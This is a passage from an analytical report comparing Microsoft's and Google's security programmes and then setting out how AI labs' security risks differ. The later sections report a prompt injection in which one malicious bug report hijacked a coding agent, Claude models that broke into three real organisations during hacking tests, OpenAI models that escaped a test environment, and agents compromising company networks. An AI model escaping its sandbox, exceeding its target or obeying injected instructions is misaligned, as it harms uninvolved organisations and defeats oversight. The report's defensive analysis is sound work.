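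Google's claim about phishing covered only takeovers of employees' accounts. Google stopped those takeovers, and the three later losses happened in other ways, so none of them contradicts the claim.

### Why three programmes can't settle the question

There are only three programmes, and two took place at the same company. They are also well known because large companies survived to write about them, so they are a poor sample of what firms have tried after a security failure.

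None of these programs had a control group, so nobody knows how many intrusions Microsoft would have suffered since 2023 without its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). Other companies adopted hardware keys and automatic key replacement in the same years, and Microsoft might have adopted them without SFI, though more slowly.

Attackers also changed, and so did the people looking for flaws. In May 2026 Microsoft's monthly patches covered 130 flaws. In November they covered 1,259, the second month in a row above 1,000, The Hacker News reported. Microsoft's developers can't have become careless enough in six months to explain that increase. AI systems have made it much easier to search old code for flaws, and Microsoft uses them itself. A rising count may therefore be good news, just as the falling bulletin counts after 2002 did not entirely reflect better code.

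Outsiders also find more security failures at Microsoft because they scrutinise it more. Since the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, journalists and researchers have had a good reason to look for further examples. Some of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 might have stayed hidden at a company that attracted less attention.

The evidence is strongest for specific controls that people can check, such as hardware keys, and much weaker for the broader claim that a programme changed how people weigh security against a deadline.

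Microsoft is better placed than outsiders to judge whether behaviour changed. It brought product teams into SFI in what it called engineering waves, so some teams started earlier than others. Someone with its internal records could compare the rate of serious flaws in new code between early and late teams over the same months. Microsoft probably started with the riskiest teams, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would still be more informative than the company-wide totals.

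### Measures that are harder to game

Unannounced tests are the best substitute for real attacks. A company can hire people to try to steal a decoy signing key or read an executive's mail, without warning the staff who should stop them. It then records how often they succeed and how long it takes anyone to notice. Microsoft has such a team and reported strengthening its protection of signing keys because of the team's findings. Publishing how often the team succeeds each year, under the same rules, would be more convincing.

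A few tests won't prove much. If testers fail in all 20 independent attempts, their true success rate could still be about one in seven, because at that rate 20 straight failures would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Managers could also make the rules so narrow that testers can't succeed, so someone outside the tested division should set the rules.

The age of a division's exceptions is more informative than their number. The age of the oldest one would show how long the division has put off its hardest cases. Google could have used such a figure during the long final stage of BeyondCorp. A manager might close an old exception and open an identical one the next day, so age should be counted from when the system first became exempt, not from the date on the latest form.

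The number of releases that executives delay for security is the most direct record of how they choose between security and speed. A company needs to report it alongside the number of delays that security staff asked for and did not get. Otherwise it could hold back a few unimportant products and report only those. The refused requests matter more because a low number of delays can also mean that teams fix problems early.

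Microsoft's Russinovich admits that early in SFI, teams met their targets and then some of the same problems came back. He lists better measures, including how quickly systems drift from a safe state and how long a repair lasts before it fails. He says some gains had lasted for months by February 2025, but he doesn't give the drift rate or the average time to failure. An auditor could collect similar evidence with little work by picking 50 repairs at random a year after teams reported them complete and checking whether each one still works.

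Another useful measure is who finds serious flaws first. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that its own researchers had found more than 48 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had published that year. A company could raise this figure by reporting many trivial flaws, so it should count only the most severe ones and record how long each was live before anyone noticed it. The Entra Connect Health flaw went unnoticed for 109 days.

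## Why Microsoft's earlier gains eroded

In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board told Microsoft that it had drifted from Gates's 2002 memo. At the House hearing that June, Congressman Menendez asked Brad Smith, who had been at Microsoft since before the memo, whether that was true. Smith said no, according to the official U.S. House record. He explained that Microsoft had hired so many security experts that other employees came to think they could rely on "those people alone".

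Microsoft had learned before 2002 that a few specialists couldn't secure everyone else's code, and Lipner later called it naive to think they could. Staff may have drifted back to that way of thinking. The Exchange Online developers who assumed that a code library checked the type of signing key were relying on someone else's security work.

Smith's explanation also leaves out cases in which the specialists gave a warning but lost the argument, or in which Microsoft planned a fix but did not finish it.

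### The danger moved from code to operations

Microsoft designed the SDL to secure software before release, but by the 2010s an attacker could do more damage by stealing a key from a login system that was already running.

As early as 2014, Scott Charney, who led Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, wrote in *Looking forward trustworthy computing* that processes designed for "boxed products on a three-year ship cycle" were no longer sufficient, because of state-backed attackers and the constant changes to cloud services. By then his group also ran Operational Security Assurance, a counterpart to the SDL for online services. In Microsoft's *Expert Profile*, Russ McRee of the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws, also says he thinks the fairly uniform way of fixing products doesn't suit cloud services.

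Even so, Microsoft kept describing its progress largely in terms of products. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing*, a collection published in January 2022, reported that the response centre had assessed more than 70,000 possible flaws and published over 7,600. In it, a manager described how Microsoft had extended the SDL to Linux, macOS, open-source code and AI. This work was useful, but nobody was replacing the consumer signing keys at the time.

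The change in the threat explains how a company could keep following its old process and still become less safe, but not why Microsoft responded more slowly than competitors facing the same change. The Board found that the other major cloud providers had all worked on the problem of stolen keys after Aurora and the RSA theft. Microsoft also knew how to fix the problem, because it had automated key replacement in its login system for organisations.

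### The end of a separate security group

On 18 September 2014 Microsoft announced 2,100 job cuts, part of a plan to cut 18,000. The 2,100 included an undisclosed number in the Trustworthy Computing group, the central team that had led the programme since 2002. According to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*, the group's remaining engineers moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division and its policy staff to the legal department. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Shutting Down Standalone Trustworthy Computing Group As Part Of Its Layoffs* noted that they would report to Scott Guthrie, who ran the cloud business, and to Smith, then the general counsel.

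In the trade press, Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that Microsoft had "effectively shut down" its Trustworthy Computing group, and Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon* also treated the group as closed.

Charney objected four days after the announcement. He wrote that he had designed the changes, that he would still lead the Trustworthy Computing team from inside the cloud division, and that the team would keep responsibility for the SDL and Operational Security Assurance across the company. He expected faster decisions and closer work with the engineers building the cloud. An expert quoted in eWEEK's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* agreed, arguing that security staff who are part of the business from the start don't have to keep coming back later to demand changes.

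That is a reasonable argument, and Microsoft's experience before 2002 supports it, since a small team of outside advisers had not been able to keep up with Windows. The weak point in Charney's plan was that the engineers now worked in Guthrie's division, which had to catch up with Amazon in cloud computing. If a security team there wanted to delay a cloud feature, its own boss had a strong reason to refuse. Charney also wrote that Microsoft had "security in our DNA". The plan depended on that being true, because it made the security engineers somewhat less independent on the assumption that the rest of the company no longer needed as much pushing.

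It is hard to say how much harm this did. The major failures came later, when Microsoft left the key check out of its library in 2018 and stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021. But Nadella also became chief executive in 2014 and made the cloud the company's priority, so an independent group might have lost the same arguments. Outsiders can't tell how much expertise left, because Microsoft never disclosed how many of the group's jobs it cut.

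Microsoft later seems to have wanted to restore some of its security staff's independence from the engineering divisions. The deputy security chiefs it appointed in 2024 work with those divisions, as Charney wanted, but they belong to a separate security office.

### Andrew Harris's warning

On the morning of the June 2024 hearing, ProPublica published the most detailed account of Microsoft putting commercial aims ahead of a security warning. The account came from Andrew Harris, a login specialist who had worked for the US Defense Department before joining Microsoft in 2014.

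In 2016 Harris was investigating an intrusion into an American technology company's cloud. After months of work he found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program that runs on a customer's own server and lets staff log in once for everything, including cloud services. AD FS signs login tokens with a private key. An intruder who took over the server could copy the key and forge a token for anyone in the organisation. The cloud service would accept the token, and the intruder would look like a legitimate user in the logs. Storm-0558 later forged tokens in much the same way, using one of Microsoft's own keys.

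The response centre declined to act on Harris's report. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, which they considered the "security boundary" that mattered. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time.

Harris then went to the team responsible for login products. He accepted that a full repair would take time, and proposed that Microsoft meanwhile tell customers to switch off the single login to the cloud. By his account, the product manager Mark Morowczynski discussed this with the director, Alex Simons, and rejected it in 2017. Harris recalls two objections:

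- A public warning would tell attackers about the weakness.
- The change would annoy the US government, whose staff logged in with smart cards that would no longer get them into the cloud. That could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.

The team also worried about Okta, a rival whose customers had to log in twice. Harris says Morowczynski called the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one" and told him a replacement for AD FS was on the team's road map.

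Late in 2017 the security company CyberArk published the same attack and named it Golden SAML, after the token format AD FS uses. Harris asked again, but neither the response centre nor the product team changed its decision. He took the problem to Hayden Hainsworth and to Bharat Shah, a vice-president who ran Azure's security division and oversaw the response centre. He says they told him to take it back to the centre. In 2018 he and a colleague reported that a forged token would also get past any second login step, again without success. The security company Mandiant released tools for the attack in March 2019. Harris raised the problem with Shah again in his exit interview in August 2020.

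Four months later the SolarWinds attacks became public. Russian hackers had hidden malware in updates from SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. Once inside some of the victims' networks, they used Golden SAML to reach data in the cloud. ProPublica reported that they took data this way from the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, and got into dozens of Treasury email accounts. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering the long-term replacement in 2022.

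### How far to believe the account

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and was "aligned with the industry consensus". Smith had told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product, and that they had used Golden SAML in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft knew of. In 2024 he told the House committee that the weakness was in SAML, an industry-wide standard, and complained about the timing of ProPublica's article.

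CyberArk recalled that when it described the attack to a group of researchers before publishing, most asked what the big deal was. The response centre's reasoning wasn't absurd, since an intruder who controls an organisation's login server can already do a great deal of damage.

Harris has reasons to be harsh on Microsoft. He works for a competitor, CrowdStrike, and he resented CyberArk getting credit for something he had found first. Several people confirmed parts of his story: the manager who sent him to the response centre, a New York police official he warned about AD FS, and three former colleagues who remembered his complaints. But they can't confirm what Morowczynski said to him, and neither Morowczynski nor Simons returned ProPublica's calls.

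It therefore seems well established that Harris gave the warning repeatedly and that Microsoft didn't act on it. His claim that the Pentagon contract was the deciding reason is plausible but rests mostly on his word.

Microsoft's failure to warn its customers is the hardest part to defend. The New York police switched off the single login after Harris explained the risk, so at least one large customer preferred the inconvenience to the risk. Others couldn't make that choice because they weren't told. Gates's 2002 memo had told staff to choose security over features, and a single login is a feature, so this is about as direct a breach of the memo as outsiders are likely to find.

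When a team and its security adviser disagreed about a release, the SDL required an executive to sign a report accepting the risk. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that an executive did this for AD FS, which was already on the market, so there was no release to delay.

### Pay, promotion and security as a product

Former members of the response centre told ProPublica that product managers had little reason to help them, because the managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the centre for four years from 2016, said that people in Azure won promotion for "the next new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs. The centre was also short of staff and received hundreds or thousands of reports a month. Dustin Childs, another former employee, said staff therefore learned to look for reasons not to fix flaws. They often put repairs off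 to the next version of the product, which could be years away.

These are former employees' recollections, and at least one of those employees left before Harris reported the flaw. But the recollections are consistent with each other and with Microsoft's decision in 2024 to add security to every employee's performance review.

Microsoft also charged extra for some security features. After SolarWinds, it built a good way to detect the effects of a Golden SAML attack, but offered it only in Sentinel, a paid product. When Senator Marco Rubio asked in 2021 what Microsoft had done about the weakness before the attack, Smith listed steps that customers could have taken, including buying two Microsoft products. The log used to detect Storm-0558 was also a paid extra.

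A company that charges for detection has a reason to leave it out of the basic service. Smith told the House committee that he knew of no bundling that limited customers' choice of security products, and that Microsoft received only about 3 per cent of federal IT spending, but neither point addresses the complaint about what customers get if they don't pay more. Selling security separately mostly affected which customers could detect an attack. There is no evidence that Microsoft left flaws unrepaired to sell protection against them.

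Commercial pressure to do better was weak even after the Board's report, because Microsoft stood to lose little. Congresswoman Laurel Lee asked Smith whether moving staff to security work had affected Microsoft's revenue forecasts, and he said he wasn't aware of any change so far. He added, as reassurance, that customers he had just met in Stockholm didn't want to switch to another supplier.

### Plans that nobody had to revisit

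Some of what went wrong in 2023 happened because Microsoft had not done work it had intended to do, such as automating key replacement in its consumer login system. The replacement for AD FS that Morowczynski mentioned in 2017 took another five years.

Microsoft ran two login systems during the same years. One replaced its keys automatically, while the consumer system relied on staff to keep choosing to do this risky and tedious job themselves, and they stopped. The comparison is imperfect because the consumer system was older and harder to change, but a general decline in staff attitudes would not explain the difference.

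Some of SFI's early repairs eroded in a similar way, even though the chief executive was getting regular reports. Russinovich blames unclear ownership, a lack of software to enforce the repairs, and people moving to other work once they had delivered a repair. One repair, for a flaw that let users log in across the boundary between two organisations, lasted only after someone took responsibility for it.

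The team that runs the consumer login system has since shown a better way. Some applications accepted only one specific certificate, a digital identity document, and would break if it changed, so replacing a stolen or expired one was slow and difficult. The team changed the code to prevent new applications from working this way. It put the existing ones on a temporary list and removed each one only after it no longer depended on a single certificate. Because the code enforces the rule, nobody has to remember it, and the list shows how much work is left.

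Forgetting explains only part of the erosion. Harris reminded Microsoft about AD FS for more than three years without effect. An alert about an old key would have helped only if the person who received it had the authority and motive to act.

The four causes probably reinforced each other. As the cloud grew, neglecting Microsoft's old login systems became far more dangerous, but the company rewarded people for building new things. The 2014 reorganisation may have made that incentive harder to resist, though this explanation has the weakest evidence of the four. The strongest evidence is for unfinished work that nobody revisited, because Microsoft itself told the Board about the missing alert and the unfinished automation.

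### Google's shared systems

After Aurora, Google built much of its response into systems its products share, such as its token database and automatic key replacement. It also told the Board that it had shortened the life of tokens it couldn't record. A team building a new Google product can't easily skip these protections, even when its deadline is close.

Microsoft used several code libraries to check tokens. The Board found that this made it harder to check tokens correctly everywhere and slowed the repair in 2023. A mistake or a missed update in one library could leave some services exposed.

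This suggests that security work lasts longer when a company builds it into shared systems, but Google's record is weaker evidence than it looks. The description of its logins comes from Google alone. The company also let exceptions to BeyondCorp accumulate for years, so its security still slipped where the shared systems didn't apply.

Microsoft also had a harder job than Google. Google mostly runs its own services and can change them when it likes. Microsoft also sells software, such as AD FS, that runs on customers' servers, and many customers would have been angry if an update had broken their logins. Google's token records wouldn't solve that problem. The Board noted that the method doesn't work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's login.

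### Warning signs for a board of directors

A company's directors can't inspect its code, but they can ask each quarter about decisions that nobody has revisited. Four signs would have appeared well before the failures at Microsoft and Google:

| Warning sign | What directors should ask for | Where it would have shown up |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions without an end date | Every open-ended exception, with its owner and what an intruder could reach through it | Google staff who stayed on the old network |
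| Postponed migrations | The original date, the current date and the protection in place until then | Microsoft's consumer login system and the replacement for AD FS |
| Security staff overruled without a record | Serious warnings that the company closed without a repair, and who closed them | Harris's reports from 2016 to 2020 |
| Old credentials still valid | The oldest working keys and accounts, with their planned retirement dates | The 2016 signing key |

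Old credentials are the easiest to check, because software can list them. Microsoft was due to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but Storm-0558 was using it by May 2023. If directors had seen a list of old credentials every quarter, they would have had about eight chances to ask why the key still worked.

Postponing a migration is sometimes reasonable. Microsoft had good reason to stop replacing keys by hand after doing so contributed to a major outage. Directors should worry when a migration is delayed and nothing is done to reduce the risk in the meantime. A division could also make its list of exceptions look better by giving each one an end date ten years away, so directors should set a maximum and ask to see any exceptions that go beyond it.

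Overruled warnings are the hardest to find because they leave no record. An auditor could take a random sample of serious reports that the company closed without a fix and ask who made each decision and why. The company should also send the auditor any security concerns that staff raise when they leave. Harris raised his in August 2020. The SolarWinds hackers were already at work, but there was still time to warn customers before the attacks became public.

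Someone outside the division should collect all this. Harris's complaints kept going back to the response centre that had turned him down, and he told ProPublica that Microsoft had nothing like an inspector general. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, Congressman Bennie Thompson asked whether Microsoft had set up an ombudsman or similar process for such concerns. Smith pointed to the new deputy security chiefs and to efforts to encourage staff to speak up. The deputies may well help, but they also manage the risks that someone might complain about. Later in the hearing, Smith agreed that when one group does the work, "a separate group" should audit it.

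A quarterly review is too slow to be the main defence. Microsoft concluded in July 2026 that security foundations last only if a company checks them continuously, and an expired key should trigger an alert the same day. The directors' list should contain the cases where someone received the alert but left the key working.

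## How an AI lab's situation differs

When Microsoft learned that Storm-0558 had its 2016 signing key, it disabled the key and the forged tokens stopped working. A frontier AI company cannot disable stolen model weights this way, so it depends more on preventing the theft. It also has secrets that are harder to secure than a key.

### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

A stolen signing key is useful only while other computers accept it, and Microsoft controlled the mail system that accepted Storm-0558's tokens, so it could block them. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model in a private data centre, where the lab can't see what it is used for or switch it off. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on what users type, but the thief can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

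Leaked model weights are hard to recall. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

A thief needs expensive chips to run a frontier model, though governments and large companies have those. The commercial value of stolen weights also falls as better models come out. But a model that could help with a serious cyberattack at the time of the theft can still do so a year later, unless the targets have improved their defences.

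Weights are easier to guard than keys in one respect, which is their size. A signing key fits on a sheet of paper. Labs don't usually disclose how large their best models are, but a model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it out depends on the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
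- At 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

A lab that limits outbound data can therefore give itself days to notice a theft. The same limit would not have protected Microsoft's key.

### Methods, clusters and the credentials of AI agents

It would not protect a lab's training methods either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways an attacker might get the know-how that makes a company's models better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible.

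A lab also has to protect its computing clusters, the thousands of linked chips that train and run its models. An intruder there might copy weights while they are in use, steal computing time or tamper with a model during training. A cluster's design is also valuable, and was part of what Linwei Ding stole from Google.

AI agents create a newer problem. An agent is a program that uses a model to do tasks such as fixing code or answering email, and it needs credentials for every system it works in. It also reads text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in that text.

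The Hacker News' *Claude Code GitHub Action Flaw Let One Malicious Issue Hijack Repositories* (2026) describes a flaw, found by a security researcher, that let an attacker take over a vulnerable software project by filing a single bug report. The flaw affected projects that let Anthropic's coding agent sort and answer public bug reports automatically. Anthropic used the same set-up for the agent's own code, so an attacker could have passed malicious code on to other projects that used the agent. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of hearing about it in January and added further protections that spring. A hardware key would not have prevented an attack, because the agent was already legitimately logged in.

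### What intruders have reached at AI labs

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, wrote that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

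That was a narrow test for disclosure, because training methods were among the company's most valuable secrets and it had lost some information about its technology. Outsiders don't know how useful that information was.

OpenAI handled a suspected insider more openly in 2026. On 30 September its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company reported it to the FBI and added a camera, which filmed an engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

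OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. But *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that executives regularly used the room to discuss research and product plans, which a microphone could have recorded. The recorder had probably been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what it picked up.

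Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software. By Cathedral's account, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

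Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The company also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the whole effort took longer than 12 hours.

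The two companies also disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. Both have an interest in the answer, since Cathedral sells security to federal agencies and Anthropic was less than a month from listing its shares. But if Cathedral's agents did read messages about advanced models, those messages could have revealed training methods, even though the weights were safe.

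Outsiders had also used one of Anthropic's restricted models that spring. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too good at finding software flaws for general release and offered a preview to a few large companies and about 40 other organisations so they could secure their systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had found a way to use Mythos, and that Bloomberg's source claimed the group could use other unreleased models too. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the access to a third party. Using a model on someone else's servers doesn't give the user a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out.

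In these cases, the companies themselves are the main source for claims about what the intruders did not get. They may well be right, but Microsoft mistakenly thought it knew how far Storm-0558 had got.

### When the lab's own model breaks in

A lab can also be the source of an intrusion. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The testers had given the models a fictional target and told them to find a secret on it. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the organisations said they had not noticed the intrusions. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment.

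After their intrusions, Microsoft and Google needed to keep attackers out and limit what a dishonest employee could do. An AI lab has to do both and also contain software that can look for ways to escape, including while staff are testing whether it is dangerous.

### A capable attack for $168

Attackers now need less money and skill than they did in 2009 or 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had separate sections for office work, administration and research, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. An AI agent started with a computer connected to the network but no network account, and had to get the means to control the research section.

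AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the detailed results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

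The conditions favoured the models in several ways, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public from using the models for such attacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
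- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Unlike most companies' systems, the network was also small and did not use cloud services. A real lab would have staff looking for intruders, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15 hours is long enough for them to notice something. On the other hand, the simulation lacked a real company's old systems and employees who make mistakes.

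Irregular, another evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Irregular's and AISI's findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets lacked the gaps in AISI's network.

The $168 covers only the use of the model. An attacker would also need a model this capable with its safeguards off, which OpenAI doesn't offer the public. The attacker could get one by stealing the weights, so a theft from one lab could make attacks on the others much cheaper.

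### How the conditions compare

A lab's leaders can't assume that what worked at Microsoft or Google will work as well for them:

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2009 | Microsoft, 2023 | Frontier labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 50,000, growing slowly | About 20,000, hardly changing | About 221,000, hardly changing | Much smaller at the independent labs, but growing fast |
| Broad access needed for | Windows source code | Source code and internal tools | Running and supporting cloud services | Experiments on models and clusters |
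| Age of systems | Much old Windows code | About ten years at most | Consumer login system over 20 years old | Mostly a few years |
| Customer pressure | Public warnings from Gartner | Little in public | Governments whose mail attackers had read | Mainly for better models |
| Competition | Weak on the desktop, stronger in web servers | Weak in search | Strong in cloud services and AI | Strong, with new models every few months |
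| Code written by AI | None | None | Probably little | Over 90% at Anthropic |

Fast growth makes it harder to pass on habits. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 3,000 by mid-2025, so even if nobody left, about three-quarters of the staff had been there less than two years. Employees who joined after the 2023 intrusion know about it only if someone tells them. But fast growth also lets a lab teach many new staff its own way of working before they settle into another one.

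OpenAI and Anthropic are also young enough to have no login system from the 1990s, so they can avoid much of the slow replacement work that has occupied Microsoft since 2023. Google's AI division, by contrast, shares an older company's infrastructure, including the protections Google built after Aurora. But a young company buys much of its business software, which is how Cathedral got in.

Customers are unlikely to push labs hard to protect their weights. When Storm-0558 read government mail, the victims were Microsoft's customers. If someone steals a lab's weights, the lab's customers can keep using the model, and most of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from the lab. Customers care about their own data, so they will press labs to protect that first.

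Investors could press an AI lab to spend more on security or less. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, put Anthropic's value at about $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. A theft of model weights could destroy some of that value, which is a good reason to spend on security. But shareholders also expect growth, and Microsoft's directors tied far more of the chief executive's pay to growth than to security.

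Competition also makes delay riskier for an AI lab. Microsoft's customers had few alternatives when it halted Windows development for two months in 2002. Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI launched the model's successor in November. If a lab stopped all its work for two months, its best model might no longer be competitive.

The biggest change is that AI now writes much of the code. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae, a news site. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Google's rule that a second person must review code for its production systems dates from a time when people wrote it. A reviewer with 45 times as much to read will probably approve some of it without understanding it. AI can also review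 code, but a reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the same mistakes.

### RAND's five security levels

Labs and governments often describe the security of model weights with a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In that report Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
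|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making a modest effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

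RAND's levels are defined by the attackers a lab can withstand, so a lab can drop a level without changing anything if attackers become more capable. A $168 run on AISI's network fits easily within the amateur's budget on RAND's scale, but the work was well beyond most amateurs. The scale's dollar figures are therefore now a poor guide to what attackers can do, though the measures RAND recommended at each level are still useful.

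Nevo and colleagues expected reaching SL5 to take years and require government help. IFP, a think tank, has since proposed a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres.

It is hard to find out where the labs are on this scale. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended that the industry adopt SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks, rising to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google did not say which level it had reached itself.

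Anthropic describes its protections by the attackers they are meant to stop. The standard it adopted in May 2025 for its strongest models covers criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. This seems similar to RAND's SL3, but SL3 includes insider threats, and Anthropic had narrowed its standard that month to exclude sophisticated insiders.

AI labs don't publicly state their security levels, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offered only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that some researchers still kept model weights on their laptops, though this was becoming less common. Any lab where researchers still do this should fix it before debating whether it is at SL3 or SL4.

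### What labs say they do

Labs have published more about their controls than about their levels:

- **Limits on who can reach weights.** OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that it keeps research weights in storage connected privately to its research systems, which reduces their exposure to the internet.
- **Approval by a second person.** OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to that storage. Anthropic's 2025 standard also requires two people to authorise access to weights.
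- **Limits on outbound data.** OpenAI's research systems can send data only to approved internet addresses. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the places where it keeps weights, because of their size.
- **Separation of projects.** The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI let staff discuss some projects only with colleagues who had been admitted to them, and kept some technology on computers with no outside connection.
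- **Checks on models in internal use.** In its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists monitoring of everything a model does, including its written reasoning, and an evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

These measures are sensible, and several resemble what Google built after Aurora, but most protect weights better than methods. The two-person rule would not stop anyone from recording a meeting, and Cathedral's agents could read Slack without access to weights.

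The labs' descriptions also leave out how well the controls work. Two people might have to approve every request, but if they approve hundreds a week and never refuse one, the second approval adds little. Labs could publish how many people can access the weights, or how often testers have succeeded in copying out a decoy file.

### The case for openness

Many researchers would object to stricter secrecy, with good reason. They often make progress by hearing what another team has tried. If a lab splits its projects into sealed groups, two groups may spend months on the same failed idea, and one may never learn about a serious bug the other has found.

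Safety research also requires access to the weights. Some researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does, which they can't do through an ordinary chat window. If only a few product staff may work with the weights, fewer people can check a new model before the lab uses it. Secrecy also makes it harder for employees to warn of problems, because they can't object to what another team is doing if they don't know about it. Andrew Harris could press Microsoft about its login software because he had been able to investigate the problem.

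Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the burden of separating knowledge seriously, even though their plan centres on it. They set out five levels for protecting methods, similar to the five for weights. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification of secrets and controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, which would change daily life in a lab far more than BeyondCorp changed Google's. RAND leaves each company to decide which of its own methods justify such restrictions.

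Estimates of how much research a lab would lose at each level are mostly guesswork. The argument for openness is strongest for safety findings, which other labs can use too, and for everyday discussion between teams. It is much weaker for weights, because researchers can experiment on a model in the company's cluster without being able to take a copy. A few training methods probably deserve nearly as much protection as weights, but a lab that protects every experiment that heavily will slow its researchers down and give them a reason to work around the rules.

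## Adapting the measures to an AI lab

Microsoft could halt work on Windows because the product had a release date, and Google's BeyondCorp could grant or deny a request based on the person and the laptop it came from. AI labs often lack these conditions, so a lab needs to check for them before it copies either measure.

### A rule for particular conflicts

A lab's chief executive can write a rule like Gates's or Nadella's in an afternoon, but staff need time and a plan in order to follow it. The lab should teach the rule to every new employee in their first week.

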